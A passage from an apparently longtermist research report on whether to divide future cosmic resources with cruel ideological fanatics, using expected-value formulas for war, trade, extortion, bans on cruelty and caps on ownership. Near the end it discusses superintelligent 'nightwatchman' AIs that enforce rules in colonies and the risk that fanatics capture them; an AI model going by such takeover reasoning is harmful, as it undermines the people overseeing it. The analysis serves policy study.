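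Someone who is alarmed that fanatics might hold 1% of the universe should therefore be just as alarmed by a 1% chance of them winning all of it. But fanatics' chance of winning, *p*, may differ from the share they would get. Division is then better than fighting by

(p − f)(q + s r),

which is negative if the division gives fanatics more than they could expect to win.

An equal split per person could easily give fanatics a larger share than their chance of winning a contest. By the rough calculation earlier in this report, fanatics who want eternal punishment make up as much as 3% of humanity. Suppose they would get 3% in an equal split but have only a 0.5% chance of winning a contest. With *q* = 0.05 and *s* and *r* both 1, the division is worth 0.019 and the contest 0.045. A war would have to destroy almost 60% of all resources before the equal split was the better choice. Tomasik's own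 proposal avoids this problem because it divides resources according to each side's chance of winning. He accepts that this means "might makes right", even if we feel that everyone deserves an equal say.

No one knows how likely the fanatics would be to win. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several reasons why their chance might be higher than their present economic weight suggests. Fanatics are unusually willing to attempt coups and revolutions, and often come to power through them. They also put more into weapons. Full democracies spend about 40% less on their militaries than authoritarian states do, and North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its economic output on its military and nuclear programme.

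A contest could also create new fanatics. Althaus and his co-authors found, in what they call a crude analysis, that more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them. So the weakness of today's fanatics is a limited reason to prefer a fight, since fanatics might be in charge by the end of it.

### What a war would cost

*Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda*, a physics paper about the energy of empty space, suggests in passing that rivals for cosmic resources would probably waste a substantial fraction of those resources on war until only one rival was left. This is an extrapolation from human history, and nobody knows how large the fraction would be. The war itself might also cause enormous suffering, and Althaus and colleagues warn that wars in space could last an extraordinarily long time.

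Both sides have a reason to settle because war would destroy resources. Suppose fanatics have a 5% chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting would get them 4% of the original resources on average, so they should prefer any settlement that gives them more. Suppose also that the other owners would use their galaxies perfectly, and give suffering and flourishing equal weight. They would value fighting at 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.72. A division that gave the fanatics 14% would be worth 0.86 − 0.14, which is also 0.72. Both sides should therefore prefer any division that gives the fanatics between 4% and 14% to war.

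The range of acceptable deals is much narrower if the other owners achieve little and suffering weighs heavily. With *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 100, the other owners should concede at most 4.01%. A war would destroy some of the galaxies that victorious fanatics would have used for torture, and with these numbers that benefit outweighs the loss of everyone else's galaxies. The calculation leaves out suffering in the war itself, which could easily change the answer.

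If settlements are better than fighting, it is puzzling that anyone fights. Tomasik points out that two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of a hundred cows and avoid getting hurt. One of his guesses is that rivals disagree about who would win. If the fanatics in the example thought their chance was 30% instead of 5%, they would refuse any share below 24%, but the others should offer no more than 14%.

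Fanatics are especially prone to such mistakes. In 2014, ISIS had tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of perhaps $2 billion. It went to war with a coalition supported by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions a year on its military. Althaus and colleagues list five common causes of war and think fanaticism makes four of them worse. Besides overconfidence, these are:

- **Sacred values.** Both Jews and Muslims have holy sites on the hill in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount, and some on each side would regard any concession there as a betrayal.
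- **Leaders who don't bear the costs.** Fanatics nearly always set up autocracies, whose rulers can stay safe while their people die. Sometimes the people want war too. Tens of thousands of volunteers from more than 80 countries travelled to Syria to join ISIS.
- **Promises that nobody believes.** Finland fought the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected any territory it gave up to lead to further demands.

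Galaxies are easier to divide than holy sites, because there are so many and hardly anyone holds any particular one sacred. But dividing them would still leave one Earth to fight over. And an agreement with people who think you are evil is only worth having if something other than their word makes them keep it.

### When value does not grow in step with resources

Even if no war takes place, dividing the future and competing for all of it are equally good only if twice the resources produce twice the value. The table compares a certain 1% share for fanatics with a 1% chance that they win everything. It assumes that everyone uses their galaxies fully, for good or for ill, and that in cases where both good and bad have limits, those limits are equal.

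| What has a limit | Fanatics hold 1% for certain | Fanatics have a 1% chance of everything | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.98 | Neither |
| Good minus bad, jointly | Almost 1 | 0.98 | Division |
| Good and bad, separately | Barely above 0 | 0.98 | Contest |
| Good only | About −10^20 | About −10^20 | Almost no difference |

With separate limits, 1% of the galaxies is enough to make things almost as bad as they can get, so a small risk of that outcome is far better than a certainty of it. Values can be compared only within a row, because the first row measures value as a fraction of the best possible future and the others use the scale from the discussion of bounded value.

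According to Wiblin, MacAskill has recently been developing a "saturation view", on which diversity is valuable in itself and each further copy of the same type of life adds less value than the last. This seems to favour dividing the future, since many owners with different tastes would probably create more variety than a single winner.

The fanatics may also have aims that can be fully satisfied. Suppose they want only to punish 80 million people for ten billion years, as described earlier. Any division that leaves them a single star would make all of that suffering certain, while a fight they have a 1% chance of winning would produce a hundredth as much on average.

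This assumes that the fanatics could get hold of their victims. If they won everything, they could punish anyone. A regime confined to its own territory could punish its own subjects, but most of the people it hates would live elsewhere. It could make digital copies of those people and punish the copies, if it believed that the copies were the real sinners.

The extra suffering would also use only about 2 × 10^-36 of the reachable starlight. With *q* = 0.05, a war that destroyed 1% of the galaxies would do more harm than the certain punishment unless the exchange rate were above about 10^32. Only someone who thinks that nothing, or almost nothing, can outweigh torture would have a reason to prefer the contest here, and only if the war caused less suffering than it was likely to prevent.

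Sandberg and colleagues allow that value could also grow faster than resources. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With half the universe's matter, this agent could achieve only a quarter of the value possible with all of it, so it would prefer a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. But if suffering grew this way, a fanatic with 1% of the galaxies could cause only a ten-thousandth as much as one who owned them all. Fighting over the universe, with a 1% chance that the fanatic wins, would then bring a hundred times as much expected suffering as dividing it.

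### Ten billion owners

An equal split like the one MacAskill proposed in the Future of Life Institute interview would have ten billion owners. If one person in a million is cruel enough to use their whole share for torture, about 10,000 owners would do so. The table shows what happens with different numbers of owners if each has the same one-in-a-million chance of being this cruel.

| Number of owners | Chance that at least one is cruel | What each cruel owner would hold | Expected cruel share of the total |
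|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in a million | Everything | One millionth |
| 1,000 | One in a thousand | 20 million galaxies | One millionth |
| 1 million | 63% | 20,000 galaxies | One millionth |
| 10 billion | Practically 100% | 2 galaxies | One millionth |

Two galaxies are easily enough to exceed all past human suffering, so dividing the universe among ten billion owners would make an s-risk practically certain, while giving it all to one owner would create only a one-in-a-million chance of one. The expected amount of suffering is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the cruel owners' expected combined share, which is a millionth of the universe, or about 20,000 galaxies. With *q* = 0.05 and an exchange rate of 1, the suffering in those galaxies would cancel only 0.002% of the good elsewhere.

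The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the survey on eternal punishment suggests the true figure could be much higher. If 1% of the ten billion owners were cruel, together they would hold 200 million galaxies, the same as the 1% share discussed earlier.

The result changes if cruel owners have aims that can be satisfied. If each wanted only 80 million victims, 10,000 of them would create 800 billion. If a single owner held everything, there would be a one-in-a-million chance of someone with the same aim creating 80 million victims, or 80 on average. Dividing the future would then create ten billion times as much expected suffering.

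In the table, a sole owner is also assumed to be no more likely to be cruel than a person picked at random. This is probably too optimistic if the owner had to win a fight. According to Althaus and colleagues, leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong "dark" traits, such as narcissism and psychopathy. If the winner had one chance in a thousand of being cruel, the contest would bring a thousand times as much expected suffering as the division, assuming that cruel owners always want more.

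The ten billion could instead own everything jointly and vote on how to use it. Ten thousand cruel people would lose every vote, but Althaus and colleagues point out that a larger bloc of fanatics could trade its votes for harmful concessions. Requiring large majorities might help, but could also let minorities veto things that nearly everyone else considers very good. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a majority might ban things it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. Joint decisions would probably reduce the amount of cruelty but might also reduce *q*.

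### The case for a settlement

Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering, and he has significant reservations about space colonisation. He still argues for compromise, partly because he thinks a future without compromise could be many times worse. He is willing to let others settle space if they take precautions against suffering in return.

In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature, including the suffering in it, while animal welfarists want to remove that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning control of the future, and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0. Fighting is therefore worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species, and the welfarists could leave those alone while getting rid of most insects. He supposes each side might rate this outcome at 60.

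The stronger side gets more from a deal. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Under Tomasik's illustrative trade-off, the ecologists get about 88 instead of the 80 they would expect from fighting, and the welfarists get about 34 instead of 20.

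A settlement also works as insurance. Tomasik considers an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself. She has almost no chance of winning control of the universe, but a settlement that divided it would give her everything she wants. Many people's aims may be as easy to satisfy. Forethought's essay argues that, on many easily satisfied views, a small fraction of all resources could achieve a near-best future. For everyone else, a division protects against one bad winner taking everything, but it makes a smaller harm certain.

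These gains depend on each side caring most about different things. Tomasik says they disappear when two sets of values are complete opposites, and a retributivist who wants torture is close to the opposite of someone who wants to prevent it. The two could still avoid the losses of a war, and might agree about other matters. But while saving the elephants and removing the insects gives each side what it cares about most, giving the retributivist half the torture allows what the other side most wants to prevent.

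Tomasik thinks the universe would be easiest to divide before the first probes leave. The Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light-years across, so representatives from its edge would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at the centre, and news of the decision would take as long to travel back. Even a trillion years would allow only about 10,000 such rounds, and the expansion of space would reduce that number. But an early agreement would have to last for billions of years, during which the values of the people and machines in each galaxy might change.

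An early settlement also fixes shares according to each side's power at the time. Tomasik compares the choice of when to settle to that of start-up founders, who can sell now or hold out for a higher price. Althaus and colleagues think fanatics' prospects get worse the longer advanced AI takes to develop. If so, fanatics should want to settle early and their rivals should want to wait.

### The case for leaving fanatics out

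Althaus and colleagues doubt that the usual arguments for including everyone apply to fanatics. People with different values can often share resources. In an example they take from Moorhouse and MacAskill, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise. No such arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, because Nazism required the Jews' elimination.

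Fanatics may also interfere with their neighbours. They tend to see a huge range of behaviour as immoral, and might object to happy digital minds even in somebody else's galaxy. A small fanatical share could be a permanent source of conflict. It might also reduce *q*, if the other owners had to devote a lot of their resources to defence or gave up things that offended the fanatics.

Trying to exclude the fanatics is only worthwhile if it is likely to work. Suppose a peaceful division would give them 1% of resources, while trying to exclude them would leave a chance *w* that they fight back and win everything. If they would devote the same fraction of their resources to cruelty either way, exclusion is better only if *w* is below 1%. This is true however bad their 1% would be, and whatever the values of *q*, *s* and *r*, as long as value grows in proportion to resources.

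The attempt might instead end in a war that destroys everything. With *q* = 0.05 and *s* and *r* both 1, a division with a 1% fanatical share is worth about 0.04, and a successful exclusion is worth 0.05. Attempting exclusion is therefore worthwhile if the chance of total destruction is no more than 21%. If the other owners would use their galaxies perfectly, that limit falls to 2%. The calculation has the disturbing implication that the less good someone expects the future to contain, the more willing they should be to gamble with it to prevent cruelty.

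Althaus and colleagues, who warn against doing whatever it takes to disempower fanatics, also ask who would decide what counts as intolerable. A rule that lets the powerful exclude anyone they consider dangerous would be very useful to a fanatic who came to power. It would also exclude many people who don't want to torture anyone. If 11 to 25% of fanatics want eternal punishment, excluding all fanatics would exclude three to eight who don't for each one who does. An agreement could instead give fanatics a voice, and even a share, while limiting what they may do with it.

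Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly reject the idea that a benevolent person's safest plan is to win the contest personally. Suppose people's values never converge, and you hold a billionth of the world's power. You might increase your share a hundredfold. In their example, this would raise the value of the future, by your own standards, from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if you had all the power. But if people's values tend to converge, and a surviving humanity would achieve 10% of the possible value, you could add just as much by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000. They think someone who devotes their life to improving that chance can probably raise it by more.

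People who want to include fanatics and people who want to exclude them could therefore accept the same formula but disagree about nearly every number in it. Those who favour inclusion tend to expect a ruinous war and fanatics with limited aims. Those who favour exclusion give suffering extra weight, expect fanatics always to want more, and think the leading powers could keep them out without much of a fight. *s* may be the most important number that evidence could help settle. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 moves the break-even share from about 5% to 83%, and the survey on eternal punishment doesn't show which value is closer to the truth.

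### Whether preventing extinction is good

If humanity died out painlessly and nobody else ever settled the galaxies, the total value would be zero. In this model, preventing extinction is therefore good in expectation if the average value of the futures in which we survive is above zero. With *q* = 0.05 and a 1% fanatical share, that average is above zero at an exchange rate of 1, but at an exchange rate of 100 it is above zero only if the fanatics use less than about 5% of their share for cruelty.

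The share *f* includes the chance that fanatics win everything. If they have a 1% chance of total victory and would otherwise hold 1%, *f* is about 2%, which is still below the break-even share of 5%, but not by much.

Defenders of survival often argue that far more people will try to create good things than terrible ones, so extremely good futures are more likely than extremely bad ones. This is a reasonable argument that *f* is small. It is a weaker argument that the total is positive, because even a small *f* can exceed the break-even share if most owners achieve little or suffering weighs heavily.

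If we went extinct, aliens or another intelligent species that evolved on Earth might settle the galaxies instead. If these successors would be crueller than us, our survival could be good even if our own future had negative value. Our survival could also be bad even if our future had positive value, if they would be much kinder.

People who disagree about whether raising humanity's chance of survival is good could still agree on reducing cruelty. Suppose that chance is 80%, *q* is 0.05, and fanatics hold 1% and spend all of it on cruelty at an exchange rate of 1. Raising the chance of survival to 81% would add about 0.0004 to the expected value of the future. Cutting the fanatics' spending on cruelty to 95% of their share would add the same amount, and stopping the cruelty completely would add twenty times as much. At an exchange rate of 100, raising the chance of survival would lower the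 expected value, while stopping the cruelty would add a hundred times as much as at a rate of 1.

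## Trade, threats and bans on cruelty after a division

A regime that wants to torture people in its own galaxies might agree to stop if its neighbours offered it something else it wants. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) discusses deals that are possible because people have different moral views. In one of his examples, a vegetarian gives 1% of her income to fight global poverty, and a friend who cares about poverty gives up meat in return. Both think the world is better for it. People with opposing goals can also trade. If a supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to rival campaigns, the donations would roughly cancel out, so both might prefer to give the money to Oxfam.

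### What it would cost to buy out a fanatic

Suppose a fanatical regime owns 100 galaxies. It values a galaxy full of victims at 1.5 and a galaxy settled by its own followers at 1. If nobody interferes, it chooses cruelty everywhere and gets 150. If it settled all 100 galaxies instead, it would get only 100. It should therefore give up cruelty for anything more than 50 extra galaxies, on condition that it tortures nobody in those either. (Without that condition, the neighbours would be paying for more torture.)

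The most galaxies the neighbours should hand over depends on the exchange rate *r* and on *q*, how well they use their own galaxies. They lose *q* for each galaxy they hand over and gain *r* for each one they free from cruelty, so their limit is *r*/*q* galaxies for every one freed. If they use their galaxies perfectly and *r* is 1, they should hand over at most 100 galaxies for the whole deal, and both sides benefit from any amount between 50 and 100. If *q* is only 0.05, the limit rises to 2,000, because they lose little by giving away galaxies they use badly. If *r* is also 100, it rises to 200,000.

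To buy out a 1% share, the other owners would have to give up at least 100 million of their 19.8 billion galaxies, the least the regime would accept. With *q* = 0.05, this minimum trade would raise the total value of the future from 0.04 to 0.049 if *r* is 1, and from −0.95 to 0.049 if *r* is 100. But everyone who hates torture would benefit whether or not they contributed, so each owner has a reason to leave the contributing to others.

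Cruelty on a small scale could be harder to stop through trade. Punishing 80 million people would take about 80 gigawatts. Neighbours who add up good and bad would compare this with the flourishing the same power could support. Even with *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 100, they should offer at most 2,000 times as much power, which is less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. A regime that owned whole galaxies would gain almost nothing from such an offer. Only people who think almost nothing can make up for torture would offer enough to interest it.

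### When no price works

Some people refuse to trade what they hold sacred, and according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, attempts to bargain over sacred values can easily backfire. Jewish and Muslim fundamentalists have both assassinated leaders on their own side who were willing to compromise over the Holy Land. A ruler who traded away the right to punish the wicked might be in similar danger.

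Ord suggests that a currency that buys only moral services could make people less anxious about trading sacred things for ordinary ones. For example, a regime that would never spare sinners in exchange for galaxies might spare them in exchange for a promise that nobody anywhere will destroy its holy books.

Trade also fails if the regime wants little except punishment. In the example, it accepts extra galaxies because it also values settling them. If it valued settlement only a thirtieth as much as punishment, it would want 29 galaxies for each one it spared, but neighbours with *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 1 would offer at most 20. If it saw no value in settlement, no number of galaxies would persuade it.

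### How much trade can achieve

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether trade could produce a nearly ideal future even if few people, perhaps only one in a million, try to do what is best. They compare this minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but could get most of the coins, because their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, most people might be happy with a wonderful society in the Milky Way and let a few utilitarians have all the other galaxies.

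Moorhouse and MacAskill think that many of the differences that make such deals possible would remain in a very advanced society. Groups might differ in whether they care about getting rocky planets or resources close to home, how patient they are, and how willing they are to take a chance on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Superintelligent AI could also find deals that people would miss, negotiate them with little effort and write contracts that nobody can break.

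Buying out a fanatical regime could therefore take fewer resources than the example suggests. If it cared most about the stars nearest Earth and its neighbours didn't, one of those stars might be worth more to it than a remote galaxy.

The gains from trade shrink if both sides have linear preferences and don't care when or where they get their resources. For someone with linear preferences, each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last. Suppose one group wants to create as much of one kind of bliss as possible, and another wants to do the same with a quite different experience. Each wants the other's galaxies and has only galaxies to offer. They could still gain if one use of a galaxy suited them both, but the best use for each is probably too specific for that.

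Groups with similar values can find trade harder than groups with little in common. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods, and no single act of worship can serve both. Either would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, than from a deal with the other.

Linear preferences are unusual today, but they may spread. Once people are extremely rich, they will have satisfied the desires that need only limited resources, and will care more about whatever they always want more of. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of a longer essay, MacAskill suggests that some might collect galaxies like stamps. If they did, altruists who want to do what is best could buy few extra galaxies, so it would matter how many they started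 with. The longer essay roughly guesses that such altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If they were one in 1,000 of the population, they would be about 1% of people with linear preferences.

### Threats to create what others hate

Someone who has nothing to sell can still make threats. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob does. Alice threatens to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he agrees or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there.

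An extorter could demand no more than neighbours would give a fanatic. With *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 100, the neighbours would give up 2,000 galaxies to save one from torture. Somebody with about ten million galaxies, one for every 2,000 of theirs, could in principle extort everything they own.

Fanatics may be better at extortion than at trade. Althaus and colleagues point out that if a fanatic who thinks you are evil threatens to kill you unless you help, you will probably believe the threat. You would have more reason to doubt a promise to support you in return. Neighbours could therefore take a regime's threat of torture seriously and still not trust its promise to stop once they had met its demands.

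Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small risk that people carry out such threats could cancel much of what trade achieves. The table shows what they expect on different moral views if executed threats use up a small but meaningful fraction of all resources.

| How value works | Would the future be mostly great? |
|---|---|
| Good minus bad has an upper limit, and bad doesn't weigh heavily | Probably |
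| Good minus bad has an upper limit, and bad weighs heavily | Probably not |
| Good has an upper limit, and bad counts separately | Probably not, and the total would be zero at best |
| Good has no upper limit, and bad doesn't weigh heavily | Uncertain |
| Good has no upper limit, and bad weighs heavily | Probably not |

If society could prevent these threats, they think trade would fall short only on views where value keeps growing in proportion to resources. But they doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They also say they haven't studied threats closely. Few researchers publish on the subject, partly because learning about threats might lead people to make them.

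In his summary, MacAskill writes that trade and partial agreement about ethics should keep the expected value of the future comfortably above 1% of what is possible, at least if we exclude s-risks, which he calls "a big caveat". It isn't clear whether his estimate of 5 to 10% also excludes them. If it does, it is closer to *q* than to the value of the whole future, and we still have to subtract the suffering.

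One defence against threats is to commit never to give in. An extorter who believes the commitment has no reason to make a threat, but one who doesn't believe it, or who has already made a binding commitment, may still make the threat and carry it out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes another approach, which is to give an AI agent that bargains for someone an extra, harmless goal. For instance, the agent might care as much about preventing the manufacture of useless glass cubes as about preventing torture, and respond to threats of either in the same way. An extorter could then get just as much by threatening to make cubes, and if bargaining failed, carrying out that threat would produce glass cubes instead of torture.

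Giving the agent an extra goal has the advantage that extorters lose nothing by going along with it. But they must believe that the agent really has this goal, and if it responds to both kinds of threat in the same way, they have no reason to switch from threats of torture to threats involving cubes. Making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of torture would give them one. None of this would stop a fanatic who wants the suffering for its own sake.

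### Why paying for restraint rewards cruelty

Ord notes that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to stop. To avoid wasting their money, the vegetarians need to know whether he would have eaten meat without the prospect of payment. A contract can penalise someone for breaking a promise, but it can't show whether he would have behaved well without being paid.

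Suppose the neighbours offer every cruel owner half a galaxy for each galaxy spared. If cruel owners hold 1% of all galaxies, the neighbours give up 100 million galaxies. If the owners of another 10% also claim to be cruel, the total rises to 1.1 billion.

People who only pretended to have cruel aims would do no harm if the payments stopped. But MacAskill worries that some groups might modify themselves to really want what others hate. If the owners of 10% of the galaxies gave themselves cruel aims, and the deal fell through for one in ten of them, another 1% of the universe would fill with victims, which is as much cruelty as there would have been if nobody had offered to pay.

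Ord isn't very worried that such incentives could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse. This is less reassuring when the offers are ransoms, because one neighbour may be right that paying will save the victims next door, even if a general habit of paying creates many more victims elsewhere. Ending the payments also wouldn't change the aims of anyone who had already become cruel to collect them.

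### A ban that applies in every share

A ban on cruelty would avoid rewarding people for wanting to be cruel. Althaus and colleagues imagine an "intergalactic constitution" for the period after very advanced AI is developed. They think its most important provision would plausibly be a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Owners would have to obey it even inside their own territory. Althaus and colleagues see this law as an extension of current human rights law, which bodies such as the International Criminal Court enforce very imperfectly.

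Under the formula for a divided future, with *f* = 0.01, *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 100, the ban would have to prevent about 95% of the suffering for the total to reach zero. The other owners contribute 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, while a fully cruel owner subtracts 0.01*r* = 1. The ban would therefore have to reduce that 1 to no more than 0.0495.

| Exchange rate (r) | Total value without a ban | Total value if a ban prevents 95% of the suffering | Prevention needed to break even |
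|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.049 | None |
| 10 | −0.05 | 0.045 | 51% |
| 100 | −0.95 | About 0 | 95% |
| 1,000 | −9.95 | −0.45 | 99.5% |

A ban could also have drawbacks. If surveillance or loss of freedom reduced *q* from 0.05 to below 0.04, the ban would do more harm than good at an exchange rate of 1. At a rate of 100, a fully effective ban would be worth having even if it destroyed all the good in the other shares.

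Fanatics might refuse to sign, but a ban could make peace easier. In the earlier example of a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, both sides preferred any division that gave the fanatics between 4% and 14% to fighting. Suppose again that the fanatics value punishment 1.5 times as much as settlement. Under a ban, they would want at least 6%, but the others could concede up to 28%, because the galaxies they gave up would no longer be used for torture. This works only if the fanatics have some other use for their galaxies, since a deal with an effective ban offers nothing to fanatics who want only to punish.

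The wording of the law leaves gaps. An owner who kept suffering minds as workers could claim that the suffering was a side effect, not deliberate. The word "involuntary" allows people to choose pain, for example for religious reasons, but an owner might exploit it by designing victims who consent. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a related worry about digital minds built to serve willingly and never complain.

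Althaus and colleagues would also ban acts that people with other moral views, including fanatics, find extremely bad, such as gratuitously burning holy books, unless there are very strong reasons to allow them. This might make the constitution easier for fanatics to accept, but it could also give them grounds to object to happy digital minds in someone else's galaxy.

### Enforcement before settlement

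Punishing crimes would hardly work between galaxies. News from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes about 2.5 million years to reach us, and a police force would take at least as long to get there. Even then, a well-defended regime might keep it out.

Violations of a ban on cruelty would also be hard to detect. From a distance, a star whose computers run tortured minds would probably look much like one whose computers run happy minds. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives an example in which Earl, on Earth, agrees to run blissful minds for Andy, in Andromeda, if Andy runs copies of Earl. Earl can't easily tell whether Andy is doing so. If Andy cheats, Earl may run the blissful minds for two million years before he finds out.

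The essay proposes putting enforcement inside each territory before anyone settles it. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would remain more powerful than the colony that grew up around it. It would watch heavy industry, check what computers were running, and stop anyone from building an AI that could overpower it. Any probe the colony launched would have to carry a copy. The colonists could govern themselves, subject to a short list of prohibitions, including one on creating astronomical suffering. The nightwatchman might also enforce contracts and collect taxes, so that owners couldn't leave others to pay for things that benefit everyone.

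Settlers would have to wait while people designed the nightwatchman and agreed on its rules. The delay would put very few galaxies out of reach, but people may not wait. *Carving up the future* recounts that Spain and Portugal agreed on a treaty to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, even though they had no maps and Columbus insisted that he had reached Asia. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that decisions about who owns space, and what legal rights digital minds have, could become permanent soon after very advanced AI arrives.

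The nightwatchman essay calls for 100% reliability, partly because a single colony might destroy the universe if physics allows it. A ban on cruelty could still do a great deal of good even if it occasionally failed. If one in a thousand nightwatchmen in the fanatics' share failed, and all the territory they guarded filled with victims, the total would fall by only 0.001 at an exchange rate of 100. But someone who thinks that nothing can make up for torture would consider even one failure too many.

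A more serious danger is that fanatics might take control of the nightwatchmen. An effective ban prevents cruelty in 1% of the galaxies, but fanatics who controlled the enforcement system could fill every galaxy with victims. The ban therefore reduces expected suffering only if the chance of a takeover is below about 1%. If every nightwatchman had the same design, a single flaw could expose them all. Using many designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Inspectors from rival groups could share the work, but they might collude, and without force behind them they could only report what they found.

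According to Forethought's essay, the proposal depends on strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules, and its authors would probably oppose it without them. Today's governments can't offer such guarantees, because a system that detects terrorists can also find political dissidents.

The essay also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another, since an accident in one galaxy could then no longer destroy the rest. But the authors acknowledge that this wouldn't prevent suffering risks, and a patient regime could wait until the nightwatchmen were off. They think the vast majority of lives might come after that point. With *r* = 100, the total would be negative if more than about 5% of the suffering the regime could ever cause came after the switch-off.

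### Caps and joint decisions

Limiting how much anyone can own would be simpler than inspecting every computer. It would do little to reduce suffering under the original division, because many small cruel owners can cause as much as one large one. A limit could matter more once people start to trade galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises the permanent inequality in a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which people have permanent property rights in space and some buy up other people's galaxies. Fanatics could also use such a market to increase their share.

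Suppose ten billion owners start with two galaxies each. Of them, 98% are content with one and trade the other for things closer to home. Another 1% want as much flourishing as possible and 1% want as much suffering as possible, and these two groups each buy half of the traded galaxies. The cruel owners then go from 200 million galaxies to 5.1 billion, about a quarter of the total. A cap of two galaxies per person would keep them at 1%.

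The same cap would stop benevolent buyers, who might have used the galaxies much better than the sellers. It would also prevent neighbours from giving a cruel owner galaxies as part of a deal. Enforcing it would mean stopping owners from secretly pooling their galaxies. Requiring every buyer to accept a nightwatchman would be more targeted, but it would bring back the need for inspection.

If everyone made decisions jointly, no one would have private territory in which to be cruel, but the outcome would depend on the voting rule. If everything were legal unless 95% of voters banned it, fanatics could block a ban on torture if they make up 6 to 12% of humanity, as Althaus and colleagues estimate. If nothing were legal until 95% approved it, fanatics couldn't get torture approved, but they could block happy digital minds or any other use of a galaxy that offended them.

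Simple majority rule would remove both vetoes but could outlaw things that only a minority values. In his summary, MacAskill compares this to most rich countries criminalising MDMA and psychedelics, which are arguably the best goods money can buy for someone who cares only about pleasure. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people may vote to show loyalty to a group rather than to express what they think is right.

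A founding agreement could combine the two systems by banning cruelty from the start, requiring a very large majority to change the ban, and leaving most other decisions to separate owners. Fanatics could then use their veto only to keep the ban in place. They would still have to accept the ban first, or the others would have to impose it.

The terms could depend on when people negotiate. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many people today mostly want goods they can soon have enough of, but once they are very rich, they may care mainly about getting more galaxies. Some fanatics might therefore be more willing to give up cruelty now, in return for safety and prosperity, than after they already have both. Althaus and colleagues expect that the first people to build a superintelligent AI that does what they want will have extraordinary bargaining power over such an agreement, and those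 people may not need to offer the fanatics anything.
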